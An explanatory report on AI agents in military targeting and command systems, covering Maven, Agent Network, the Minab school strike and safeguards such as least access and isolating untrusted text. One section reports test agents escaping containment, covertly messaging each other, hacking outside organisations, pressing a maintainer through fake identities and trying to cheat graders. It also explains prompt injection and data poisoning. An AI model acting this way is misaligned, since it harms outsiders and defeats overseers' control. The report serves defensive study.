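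Rare unlawful proposals are harder to find by repeating the test. If an agent proposed an unlawful strike once in every 100 runs, 30 test runs would miss it 74% of the time. Testers would need about 300 clean runs to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. A simple program can help by rejecting any strike on the hospital, whose location is on a list of protected sites. A strike on the old bridge is harder to judge because the enemy needs the bridge for ammunition and the town needs it for food, so someone on the staff has to weigh one against the other.

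## How agents coordinate forces and targets in the field

A brigade staff may have hours to decide whether to strike a bridge, but to hit enemy guns that have just fired, it must get information from a sensor to a firing unit within minutes. Ordinary programs can handle most of this transfer, and language models play a smaller part in it than the term "AI targeting" suggests.

### From an alert to an order

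Suppose that two hours before the river crossing, microphones on the near bank pick up artillery firing somewhere beyond the orchard. The table shows how a system like Maven might handle the detection. It combines CSIS's description of Maven's public demonstrations with a design for automatic alerts that Tadross and Jonker outline for Scale AI. Where these sources don't specify the kind of program, the table follows common practice.

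| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Signal processing picks gunfire out of the noise | Sets how strong a signal must be |
| Confirmation | A fixed rule or an agent sends a drone, and computer vision labels the video | Confirms or rejects the label |
| Choice of weapon | An ordinary algorithm ranks the candidates | Weighs what the ranking leaves out |
| Approval | Displays the evidence | Approves or refuses |
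| Order | A program fills in a form, and a language model may draft the remarks | Checks and sends it |
| Damage assessment | Computer vision compares images, and a language model may summarise reports | Decides whether to strike again |

In Scale's design, a coarse sensor that picks up something odd immediately triggers a sharper one. A simple rule could do this without an agent. Handling the number of alerts is harder. Suppose microphones produce 30 alerts an hour, mostly from thunder and the brigade's own guns, and a drone needs six minutes to check each one. A single drone can check only ten an hour, so 20 go unchecked. An agent could read the latest patrol reports and move the most likely alerts to the top of the list, but the drone would still miss a real enemy battery if the agent ranked it twelfth.

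Somebody then has to look at the drone's video. Pentagon data put human analysts' accuracy at 84% and Maven's at about 60%, according to Air Force Times. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Bloomberg published these figures in 2024, so the software may have improved since. Still, a headquarters should trust Maven's yellow boxes much less in fog than in clear weather.

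To choose a weapon, CSIS says, Maven's users can compare candidates by time to strike, distance and fuel, and a recommendation algorithm can rank them. This is arithmetic and needs no language model. The brigade might have three candidates:

| Weapon | Distance | Time to impact | Fuel left for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howitzers | 14 km | 3 minutes | Not applicable |
| Armed drone at 120 km/h | 20 km | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
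| Jet at 900 km/h | 180 km | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |

The drone has 45 minutes of fuel and needs 20 to fly there and back, which leaves 25. The jet has 30 minutes of fuel and needs 24, which leaves 6.

If the algorithm sorts by time, the howitzers come first. But their unguided shells can easily land 100 metres from the aim point, and a farmhouse stands 60 metres from the enemy guns. The drone's missile would be much safer for the people in the farmhouse, but if the guns usually leave after eight minutes, it would arrive too late. The officer has to choose between endangering the farmhouse and probably losing the guns. CSIS says Maven brings information on civilian populations into the same interface. Developers could also add civilian harm to the ranking, but someone would then have to decide in advance how many minutes of delay to accept to avoid one expected civilian death.

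After approval, a language model that copies the coordinates into the order could swap two digits. Changing an easting of 24150 to 21450 would move the aim point by 2.7 kilometres. A program should therefore copy the coordinates straight from the database, leaving only the remarks to the model. Once the howitzers have fired, the drone returns to check the damage. If the software wrongly reports the enemy guns as destroyed, they can still shell the crossing. If it wrongly reports them as intact, the brigade may fire again, perhaps at people who have come to help the wounded.

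Language models in Maven seem to work mostly alongside this sequence. According to CSIS, Palantir described in March 2026 an agent that received drone detections and recommended next steps. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration of planned features, not working ones, an analyst asked an assistant about the battlefield, received courses of action and also used the same window to start carrying out parts of one.

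Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* claims that Maven does in minutes work that took hundreds of people hours or even days. The time saved probably comes mainly from the clerical steps. Suppose that by hand the brigade needs six minutes to confirm the target, ten to choose a weapon, five to approve the strike and five to write the order, or 26 in all. If software makes choosing the weapon and writing the order almost instant, the total falls to about 11 minutes. Any further large saving has to come from confirming the target or approving the strike, the two steps that protect the farmhouse.

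### What changes near the front

This kind of coordination requires good connections, which units near the front often lack because hills block radio signals and the enemy jams them. If a battalion's link carries 64 kilobits a second, a 500-byte text report takes a sixteenth of a second to send, a 500-kilobyte picture takes about a minute, and the link is too slow for live video. The officer who approves the strike may therefore see the words "artillery, confirmed" without the image they are based on.

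Computing power is also scarce. Gemma 4 31B, the model with the lowest score in *MA-Bench*, has about 31 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up about 15.5 gigabytes, which fits on a computer in a vehicle. To write one token, such a model has to read nearly all of them from memory. If the computer reads 200 gigabytes a second, each token takes:

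15.5 / 200 = 0.078 seconds, so a 500-token answer takes about **39 seconds**

That is tolerable for a summary but slow for an agent that needs ten turns to finish a task. A larger model in a distant data centre would probably give better answers, but only while the link works. Ranking weapons takes so little computing that a cheap laptop can do it. A sensible design would therefore keep the ranking and the map on the vehicle and use the language model only for jobs that can wait.

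The defence company Anduril reports that it installed computers in a US brigade's combat vehicles in ten days for an exercise called Ivy Sting 5 (ASDNews, 2026). The vehicles then automatically shared supply data and target positions over a mesh, a network in which each vehicle can relay messages for others, so that messages can get around one broken link. This is the vendor's own account, and keeping vehicles connected under heavy jamming is harder than connecting them for an exercise.

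When communication links break, each unit keeps updating its own copy of the map, and the copies stop matching. Suppose a battalion loses its link at 14:00 and sends a reconnaissance team towards the orchard ten minutes later. At 14:15 the brigade's map still shows the team at the river. The algorithm uses that outdated position and ranks the howitzers first, so the shells land near friendly soldiers even though its programming has no fault.

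One safeguard is to draw a no-fire circle around each unit's last known position and expand it over time. A team walking at 5 kilometres an hour could be up to 1.25 kilometres away after 15 minutes. After an hour, the circle has a radius of 5 kilometres and may block nearly all fire in the area, including fire the team needs.

Errors can also appear when the link returns and the software merges the two maps. For example, a drone might see the guns driving away at 14:20, and at 14:30 a gunner might enter a report that the 14:05 strike destroyed them. If the software keeps the newest entry, the guns disappear from the map while they are setting up somewhere else. Sorting reports by the time of observation would work better, but only if people record that time and the clocks agree.

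Under the CAP theorem in computer science, any system that keeps copies of the same data in several places must, when its network splits, either let the copies differ or refuse some requests, as a bank might refuse a withdrawal. A battalion under fire can't wait for its map to accept an update, so the system has to let the maps differ. Permission to fire can follow the opposite rule, with the system refusing requests rather than letting records differ. If only one headquarters may assign weapons to a given target, two batteries won't both fire at it because of mismatched maps, but nobody can fire at it if that headquarters drops off the network.

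### Agent Network

The Pentagon's most direct attempt to put agents into this sequence is Agent Network, one of seven projects in its January 2026 AI strategy. The Department of War (the Department of Defense's newer name) launched the project on 25 June with a press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pentagon's AI office leads it with Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command. Agent Network builds on Palantir's command-and-control software, and a newer company, Lumbra, supplies the orchestration.

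According to the release, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. MeriTalk reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and "predictive targeting", which could mean anything from forecasting where a missile launcher will go next to proposing targets without being asked. Units would share one network of agents instead of each building its own. This should prevent duplicated work, but a fault in a shared agent would affect every unit that uses it.

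According to the release, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and commanders remain in charge of every decision. But if agents review 500 detections and present three, they have already set aside the other 497. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office also describes the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" ("kill chain" is another name for the targeting cycle). Agents might, for example, write and send the order after a commander approves a strike.

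The department set July 2026 as the deadline for first demonstrations of its seven projects. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, reported on 18 August that the department had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. There seems to be no later public news of Agent Network. The missed date is only weak evidence of technical trouble, because contracts and security approvals also cause delays, but it leaves outsiders with only the department's description to rely on.

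An intelligence security official with no direct role in the project told Defense One that many Pentagon offices are starting to deploy agents and that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. The official said governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

### The Army's new command system and its security memo

The US Army is building its own system for units in the field, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), in which many applications share a common data layer. Defense News (2025) reported in July 2025 that Anduril had won a $99.6 million contract to lead a team that includes Palantir and deliver a prototype to the 4th Infantry Division in less than a year. According to BNN Bloomberg (2025), Anduril said it had a prototype working in a field test eight weeks after winning the contract.

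On 5 September 2025, seven weeks after the Army announced the award, Gabriele Chiulli, one of its senior technology officials, signed a memo calling the prototype "very high risk". The memo, quoted in a Reuters report by Stone, said "We cannot control who sees what" and added that the Army could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Missing activity records would be especially serious in a system with agents, because nobody could reconstruct which data an agent had read before it recommended a target.

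The Army says it has since mitigated the problems, Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that Army chief information officer Leo Garciga said the Army had fixed most of the flaws within days or weeks, though one application still needed work. It also reports that Anduril called the memo outdated and that Palantir said it had found no vulnerabilities in its own platform. The memo is good evidence about an early prototype but weak evidence about the system in 2026. The claim that the Army has fixed the flaws comes from the Army and its contractors.

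NGC2 has grown quickly since then. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, working with Palantir, to lead the common data layer, which Breaking Defense called the first major contract beyond the prototype. By August NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). The Army excludes vendors that can't meet its security requirements, which should help, but numbers still count against it. If each of 40 applications had a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flaw would be:

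1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33, or **33%**

Axios also lists slow data and inaccurate AI among the threats to the system. The Army put NGC2 through a large trial at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, and Army leaders now call it "ready to scale". In *Army leaders*, the U.S. Army's account of the trial, one participant says the aim was to test "decision speed at the operational level", though speed alone would not show whether the decisions were good.

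### Delta and Asgard

Ukraine's Delta has been tested much harder than NGC2, because troops have used it throughout the full-scale war. It grew out of work by volunteers who flew drones for the Ukrainian army after Russia's first invasion in 2014. Soldiers open it on laptops, tablets and phones and see drone video, satellite images and reports on a shared map. It runs in the cloud, with servers outside Ukraine, so a missile strike on one building in Kyiv can't destroy it. But a soldier without a connection still has to work from an outdated map.

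In December 2022 Ukraine's computer emergency team warned that attackers were sending Delta users fake notices about security certificates, with links to malware that stole files and passwords. An intruder using a stolen password is hard to distinguish from the real user, so the headquarters would need to limit what each account can see and keep a record of what it does. According to the Army memo, NGC2 lacked both safeguards.

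Britain's Asgard is closer to NGC2 in maturity. It links sensors, software and weapons, and the British Army tried it in Estonia in May 2025 during an exercise called Hedgehog. The government says Asgard cuts the time to find and strike a target from hours to minutes. This claim has the same weakness as the US Army's, because it comes from an exercise and from the programme's owner. The government plans to spend more than £1 billion on a wider "digital targeting web" that would connect all the services by 2027.

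Delta has the strongest claim to be useful because soldiers have used it through years of war, and soldiers under fire tend to drop software that doesn't help them. None of the three systems has a published rate of mistaken targets, so it is hard to say which is the most accurate. All the Ukrainian drone makers that spoke with Military Times, for an article that Air Force Times carries, said they leave the final strike decision to a human operator.

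### The campaign against Iran

Pentagon planners made unprecedented use of AI in Operation Epic Fury, the US air campaign against Iran, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Some accounts describe these as 13,000 strikes, but the number of strikes may differ because one target can be struck several times.

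Published comparisons with earlier wars disagree. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies an earlier rate of about 100 targets a day. Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which implies an earlier rate that could have been almost 500. The two may count different things, such as targets a staff can process from scratch and targets that forces hit. Software explains only part of the increase in either case, because the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are ready, and many fixed targets had been in US databases for years.

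Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. Breaking Defense reports that classified use of Maven rose 89% from one month to the next, while use of its language models reached about 20 billion tokens in a day. That equals the use of 80,000 heavy individual users, at Breaking Defense's figure of 250,000 tokens each. But a few thousand busy agents could use a similar amount, because an agent processes its whole record again on every turn. The total is good evidence that staffs used the models heavily, but almost no evidence of what they used them for. The Pentagon declined to give examples, and neither it nor Palantir would comment on how well Maven had performed to the news agency AFP, Al-Monitor's source.

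Claude's role is even less certain. Kane and Chaudhry, citing a *Washington Post* report, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also attributes the claim that Claude aided targeting to press reports. Claude powered Maven's language tools at the time, so it probably helped with targeting, but these accounts do not establish that it chose 1,000 targets. "Generate" could mean that Claude proposed new targets or that it summarised the files on sites already in the database, and Maven's ranking algorithm could have set the priorities without a language model.

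### The inquiry into the Minab strike

One of the first day's targets was the primary school in Minab. The Pentagon began its full inquiry in March 2026 and had still not released the report in September. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes the pressure from Congress in July. Most of what is known about the findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose account appears in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

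They said the strike resulted from many small failures. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to finalise targets. The school's outdated record went into Maven with other potential targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. Staff had taken hours to prepare such lists before earlier wars, but with Maven they did much of the work in several minutes. Some people at Central Command also relied too heavily on the software.

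The officials also pointed to cuts in the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one from any of these teams reviewed the site before the strike. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. It is unclear whether a reviewer would have raised doubts about the school.

None of this shows that Maven malfunctioned. Given a record that called the building a naval facility, a ranking program could recommend it while working as its developers intended. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, who would normally have checked the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. These accounts fit the inquiry's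 findings fairly well. The software let people prepare the list much faster, and they either did not do the checks that would have caught the old record or did them badly.

A separate United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission also examined a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people, and that it found reasonable grounds to believe both attacks were war crimes.

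### Why strike counts say little about accuracy

The count of more than 1,000 targets includes the school. It shows how fast US forces attacked, but not whether they attacked the right places.

Striking faster also produces more mistakes per day if the error rate stays the same. If 1% of targets are mistakes, a force that strikes 100 a day makes one mistake a day, and a force that strikes 1,000 makes ten. To keep to one mistake a day at the faster pace, the staff would have to cut the error rate to 0.1%, and unless it got more people, it would have a tenth of the time for each target. Faster strikes may also save lives, for example by destroying missile launchers before they fire. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, argues that people and machines that check each other's work will make fewer mistakes than either alone, but the number of strikes doesn't show whether he is right.

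Maven's 60% accuracy at identifying objects also doesn't show how many of the 13,000 targets were mistakes. Many came from databases rather than from computer vision, and people were supposed to check them all.

The Pentagon could measure the error rate directly. It could pick 400 of the 13,000 targets at random and give analysts who had not seen the original files images of each site taken shortly before the strike. If eight of the targets did not match their database entries, the error rate would be about 2%, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 4%, or between 130 and 520 mistaken targets in the whole campaign. The check would miss errors that don't show up in images, and it would not count civilians killed near genuine military targets. At an hour per target, it would take 50 eight-hour shifts, which is little work compared with a 38-day air campaign. The Pentagon does not appear to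 have published anything like it.

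## What agents are allowed to do, and what happens when they exceed it or are misled

The harm an agent can do depends largely on its permissions. When an agent only ranks targets, an officer still has to approve the strike and may catch a bad ranking. If the agent can also send the strike order, it may do harm before anyone sees the mistake.

An agent works through an account on the network, as a person does, and the account's rights determine what it can read, write and send. Suppose the brigade at the river crossing has an agent that manages fuel:

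| Right | Use | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Checks fuel stocks and the crossing timetable | Relies on a false record |
| Write | Updates the fuel plan | Overwrites a correct figure |
| Send | Requests tankers from the division | Sends the timetable to the wrong people |

These rights are more dangerous together than apart. An agent that can read the timetable but can't send anything outside the headquarters is unlikely to leak it. If it can also read e-mails from strangers and reply to them, one misleading e-mail might be enough to make it send the timetable to an outsider.

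Some agents run under their user's own account. The fuel agent would then have all the supply officer's access rights, perhaps including access to personnel files unrelated to fuel. The people who set those rights also assumed that a human would be doing the reading. At 250 words a minute, the officer would need about 170 eight-hour days to read 10,000 documents of 2,000 words each. An agent can search them all in minutes, so access that is fairly harmless for the officer may be too broad for the agent.

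### Agents that personnel build for themselves

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its personnel access to commercial AI models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had 80,000 AI users that month and 1.5 million by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). He said the rules for using AI had been unclear, "so we just blew through that". He also said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day, which is probably too high, because two weeks later the Pentagon's AI office counted 1.6 million people who had ever used the platform (CDAO, 2026). Use has kept growing, and a senior official said the platform had more than 2 million users in one week in September (Graham, 2026).

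Since the spring, these users have also been able to build agents. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* says the tool is available to all three million personnel and requires no coding experience. A user describes the job in ordinary language, and the tool builds the agent. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that personnel built 103,000 agents in less than five weeks and used them in 1.1 million sessions. That averages about 11 sessions per agent, and a popular agent can account for thousands, so many others probably saw very little use. Some of the most popular agents draft staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require.

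By June, CDAO had counted hundreds of thousands of agents. *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Defense One page sponsored by Google, which makes Agent Designer, puts the total at more than half a million.

Agents built where the work is done can be very useful. MeriTalk reports that Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, built one with his team in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, while working alongside soldiers. He said it cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. But soldiers who know a task well may know little about what an agent's account can access. The intelligence security official who told Defense One that governing every agent would be nearly impossible was also enthusiastic about letting people build their own. Inspecting 500,000 agents for an hour each would take 250 people a full year.

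GenAI.mil's user-built agents are currently authorised only for unclassified tasks. An official told Breaking Defense that this authorisation showed the system met rigorous security controls. The authorisation presumably covers the platform as a whole, since nobody could have examined 103,000 agents individually in five weeks. A secure platform can still host an agent with poor instructions or too much access. The Pentagon plans to bring GenAI.mil to higher classification levels (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Such an agent could do more damage there.

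### Agents that act outside their instructions

An agent can do harm with permissions it was given for a good reason. In a civilian case that Breaking Defense recounts, an Amazon agent called Kiro was reportedly assigned to upgrade a software service. It deleted the service to start again, without asking anyone, and caused a 13-hour outage. Two incidents in July 2026 were more serious because the agents acted against outsiders.

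The first involved the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models by having agents attack simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press one of its maintainers to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

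Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The 21% is not a reliable estimate of Mythos 5's normal rate, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and that agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, where later agents found and used them.

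AISI had also made such behaviour easier. It gave the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and did not tell the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible without exceeding their limits. But agents also exceeded them in some runs with correct instructions.

The second incident took place at OpenAI, whose test agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used a shared internal service as a message board, reached the internet through it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages.

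The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept going for days because they wrongly believed the grading program also checked how they had found it. One agent paused because its plan might harm a real system, but another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

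OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. The first message dates from 12 May. One internal team noticed some of the activity later that month, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know what it meant. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the whole affair came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

These incidents are strong evidence that current agents can get around restrictions when a task is hard, but weak evidence of how often they would do so in a headquarters. Both organisations had reduced the safeguards and given their agents hacking tasks, whereas the brigade's agent only manages fuel. The rate also varies greatly between tests. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude broke into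 real organisations, or about one per 47,000 runs. AISI found unauthorised actions in one run out of 12, but it counted a wider range of actions and had deliberately left the internet open, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

A military network with no internet connection would have prevented AISI's agents from reaching strangers, but OpenAI's agents could still have reached one another because they communicated through a service inside the network. A headquarters has many shared services, such as file stores and the common database.

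The Anthropic incidents raise another problem for armed forces, which often train on the same software they use in war. The models were told in their prompt that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its targets as real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then went back to treating the situation as a simulation. A newer prototype stopped by itself, though later than Anthropic would have liked. A brigade's agent could make the same mistake and send an exercise request to a real fuel depot. Giving the agent an exercise account that can't reach real units is a much stronger safeguard than just telling it that it is in an exercise.

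Axios reports that researchers expect similar incidents even with better security controls. Training may be part of the cause, because OpenAI's model received rewards for runs in which it had probed the limits of its tools. A military buyer can use network settings to restrict what such a model can access, but those settings can't undo its training.

### Agents that an enemy misleads

A headquarters also has to expect deliberate attempts to mislead its agents. One method is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. Intelligence staffs read a lot of text from outsiders and enemies, including captured documents, intercepted messages and web pages.

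Agents can also mislead each other. In AISI's tests, one agent tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might follow them. In a March 2026 study described in Washington Technology's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war*, researchers at Harvard, MIT and elsewhere found agents that obeyed people other than their owners, disclosed sensitive information and spread unsafe practices to other agents.

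Filters can block many hostile instructions, but an enemy can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of them and the enemy plants 300, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95, or **95%**

This assumes that the attempts are independent. If the enemy also learns from each failure, the filter will do worse.

Training a model to follow commands more readily may also make it more likely to follow planted ones, unless the training teaches it to check who gave them. Washington Technology also cites a finding that well-known models refuse about 98% of commands from military commanders. If that figure is even roughly right, armed forces will want models that refuse less. It needs independent support, because the founder of EdgeRunner AI, which sells a military alternative, co-wrote the paper behind it.

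*Poisoned data* is false information that an enemy plants in the records an agent uses or in the examples a model learns from. Unlike a record that is merely out of date, it can be designed to look convincing. A computer-vision model trained on mislabelled pictures may learn to mistake a launcher for a lorry. If the false data is in the operational database, an agent can reason correctly and still reach the conclusion the enemy wants.

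Armies have always planted false reports, but language models make it cheap to write many that look different. Suppose the enemy plants five reports of guns in the orchard to draw fire away from its real battery. With the same odds as for the farmer's reports (1 to 4 at the start, multiplied by 4 for each report), software that counts all five as independent gets:

1/4 × 4⁵ = 256 to 1, or **99.6%**

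An officer who knew that one deceiver had written all five reports would give them almost no weight. Information about where the reports came from helps only if the enemy can't also fake five separate sources.

*Decoys* are also an old trick, but decoys aimed at software only have to fool the program that labels the images. Suppose the enemy has four real guns and eight dummies. If the software labels 60% of the guns and half of the dummies as artillery, it will mark an average of 2.4 guns and four dummies, so only about 38% of its labels will be correct. An analyst may spot the difference, but has to spend time on every dummy. Decoys apparently misled the defence's predictive model in the Chinese IFPV simulations.

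The best way to identify a decoy is usually to check it with a different kind of sensor. A radar that tracks shells won't detect a dummy gun, because the dummy never fires. But a staff that waits for radar to confirm a target gives real guns a chance to fire first, perhaps at soldiers in boats.

There seems to be no public case of an enemy misleading a military staff's agents in any of these ways. This is only mildly reassuring, because a staff might not notice such an attack and would have good reason not to disclose one it did notice.

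### Secret conclusions from permitted records

An agent can also reveal a secret by combining records that its user is allowed to read. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, gave MeriTalk a hypothetical example. An organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, all properly protected. Someone asks which units will probably have readiness problems in the next 60 days. The answer would in effect list the force's weak points, although no single document does.

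Suppose unclassified records show that the bridging company's repairs finish on Thursday, fuel is going to a village near the river's northern bend, and somebody has asked for Friday night's river forecast. Together, these facts reveal where the river crossing will take place and probably on which night. A clerk who asks the agent only why the village needs so much fuel might get the whole explanation and forward it by ordinary e-mail.

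A patient analyst could always have worked this out, but an agent does it much faster and may combine the records without being asked. Ordinary access rules do not prevent this because they check one record or dataset at a time. Twenty datasets form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and few organisations could review them all in advance.

One safeguard is to give each agent only a few datasets. Another is to check its answers before they leave the headquarters, for example by holding any message that contains a unit, a place and a future date. Both have serious drawbacks. The first limits agents' ability to combine records, which is much of what a staff wants them for, and a rule like the one above would hold almost every useful planning message. Lee's employer sells security products, and there seem to be no public figures on how often such disclosures happen, but the example is easy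 to believe because it requires only ordinary summarising.

### Limits and what they cost

The main official guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), which American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies helped to write. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, announced it on 30 April (NSA, 2026). The guidance tells organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the guidance focuses on systems of several agents, each with its own tools, permissions, data and memory. Organisations therefore have to set limits for each agent as well as for the whole system.

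#### Least access

Under *least access*, each agent has its own account with only the rights its task needs. The fuel agent could read stocks and the timetable, change the fuel plan and send requests to one address at the division. The July incidents support this limit fairly well. AISI's agents could not have contacted strangers without internet access, and AISI now requires its testers to justify that access each time. But OpenAI's agents gained rights that nobody had given them, so least access only reduces the danger.

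Restricting agents' access can delay planning. If the fuel agent lacks access to the bridging company's schedule and an officer needs 15 minutes to grant it, four such requests take up one of the brigade's twelve planning hours. A tired staff may avoid the delay by giving the agent access to everything at the start. Preparing a standard set of rights for each kind of agent before the operation would prevent most of the waiting.

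#### Separate rules for actions that can't be undone

An agent could be free to search, draft and save new versions, but need approval for irreversible actions such as deleting a record or sending a message outside the headquarters. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each approval takes two minutes, approving all of them would take six hours and 40 minutes. If only ten are irreversible, approving those would take 20 minutes. This rule should prevent accidents like Kiro's outage, but there seems to be no published trial of the rule in a headquarters.

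It can be hard to sort actions by whether they are reversible. A deletion can be undone if there is a backup, but a warning order is hard to take back once the battalions have started moving. The brigade can recall a drone, but an enemy who saw it will already know where the brigade was looking. Small reversible changes can also add up, for instance if the agent trims the fuel reserve a little every hour and nobody notices until the tankers are empty.

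#### Isolation of untrusted text

A model without tools could read a captured document and fill in a fixed form with the number of vehicles, the place and the time. An ordinary program would check the form, and the agent with tools, which sends messages, would see only that form. An instruction planted in the document could still make the first model fill in the form wrongly, but it could not easily reach the agent with tools.

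This protection follows from the design, so there is good reason to expect it to work against planted instructions. It does not stop poisoned data or decoys, because it does nothing about false numbers in the document. The extra step may take only seconds on a large computer, or most of a minute on one in a vehicle. The loss of detail is probably the bigger drawback, since the form leaves out any remark that has no field.

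#### A register of agents

A register would list each agent's owner, purpose, rights and expiry date. A tool like Agent Designer could fill in most of this automatically, so each user would spend only a minute or two on it. Inspectors could then concentrate on the agents that can do serious damage, which looks manageable even though governing every agent closely may well be nearly impossible. If 2% of half a million agents could delete records or send messages outside their unit, inspectors would have 10,000 to check. At an hour each, that would take five people a year, while inspecting all half a million would take 250.

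A register would not have prevented either of the July incidents, because AISI and OpenAI both knew which agents they were running. It is more useful against neglect, such as an agent that still has its permissions two years after its owner moved to another post.

#### The power to stop and undo

The unauthorised activity had been going on for about three days when AISI's general security monitoring detected it. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert. It is now adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and OpenAI is spending more on software that checks its models' reasoning for signs of trouble.

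Such monitoring produces false alarms. GenAI.mil's agents averaged about 180,000 sessions a week in April 2026. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, security staff would have about 180 false alarms a week to investigate, and at 1% they would have about 1,800.

To undo an agent's work, the staff needs saved versions of whatever it changed. These are easy to keep for a fuel plan, but restoring one can't take back a message that someone has read or shells that a battery has fired. Stopping the agents in the middle of an operation is risky too. If the brigade shuts them down at hour 46, people have to finish the crossing by hand, and for that they need a current copy of the plan and some recent practice. An enemy who learned what triggers the shutdown might set it off deliberately.

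### Army Cyber Command's board

US Army Cyber Command, which runs, defends and attacks computer networks, already uses several of these limits. Its agents do work that resembles the July tests more than fuel planning does, so their mistakes could be serious. A governance board at the command decides whether an agent may start doing a task unsupervised or still needs a person involved, according to Military Times reporter Ceder.

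DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that a task force set up in April trains Army Cyber Command's AI agents and tests them in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The task force then lets them work on the Army's own network and gradually loosens their limits. Each agent has the same work role as a human specialist, such as a data engineer or network analyst, which keeps its job narrow. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, described this process in October 2026.

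Eubank said that all the work still has a human in the loop. Normally this means a person approves each action, but Ceder describes daily check-ins between the agents and the human team, which could be much looser. Eubank also said an agent had done six months of an analyst's work in two days, though this has not been independently confirmed. At that speed, a daily check-in would cover about three months of an analyst's output, so people could probably look at only a sample.

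Eubank added that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". That is encouraging, but neither report gives the number of agents or tasks, or explains how the command would know if one had. The value of his statement depends heavily on how closely the command has checked what the agents did. At OpenAI, people saw some of the unauthorised activity weeks before anyone understood what it meant.

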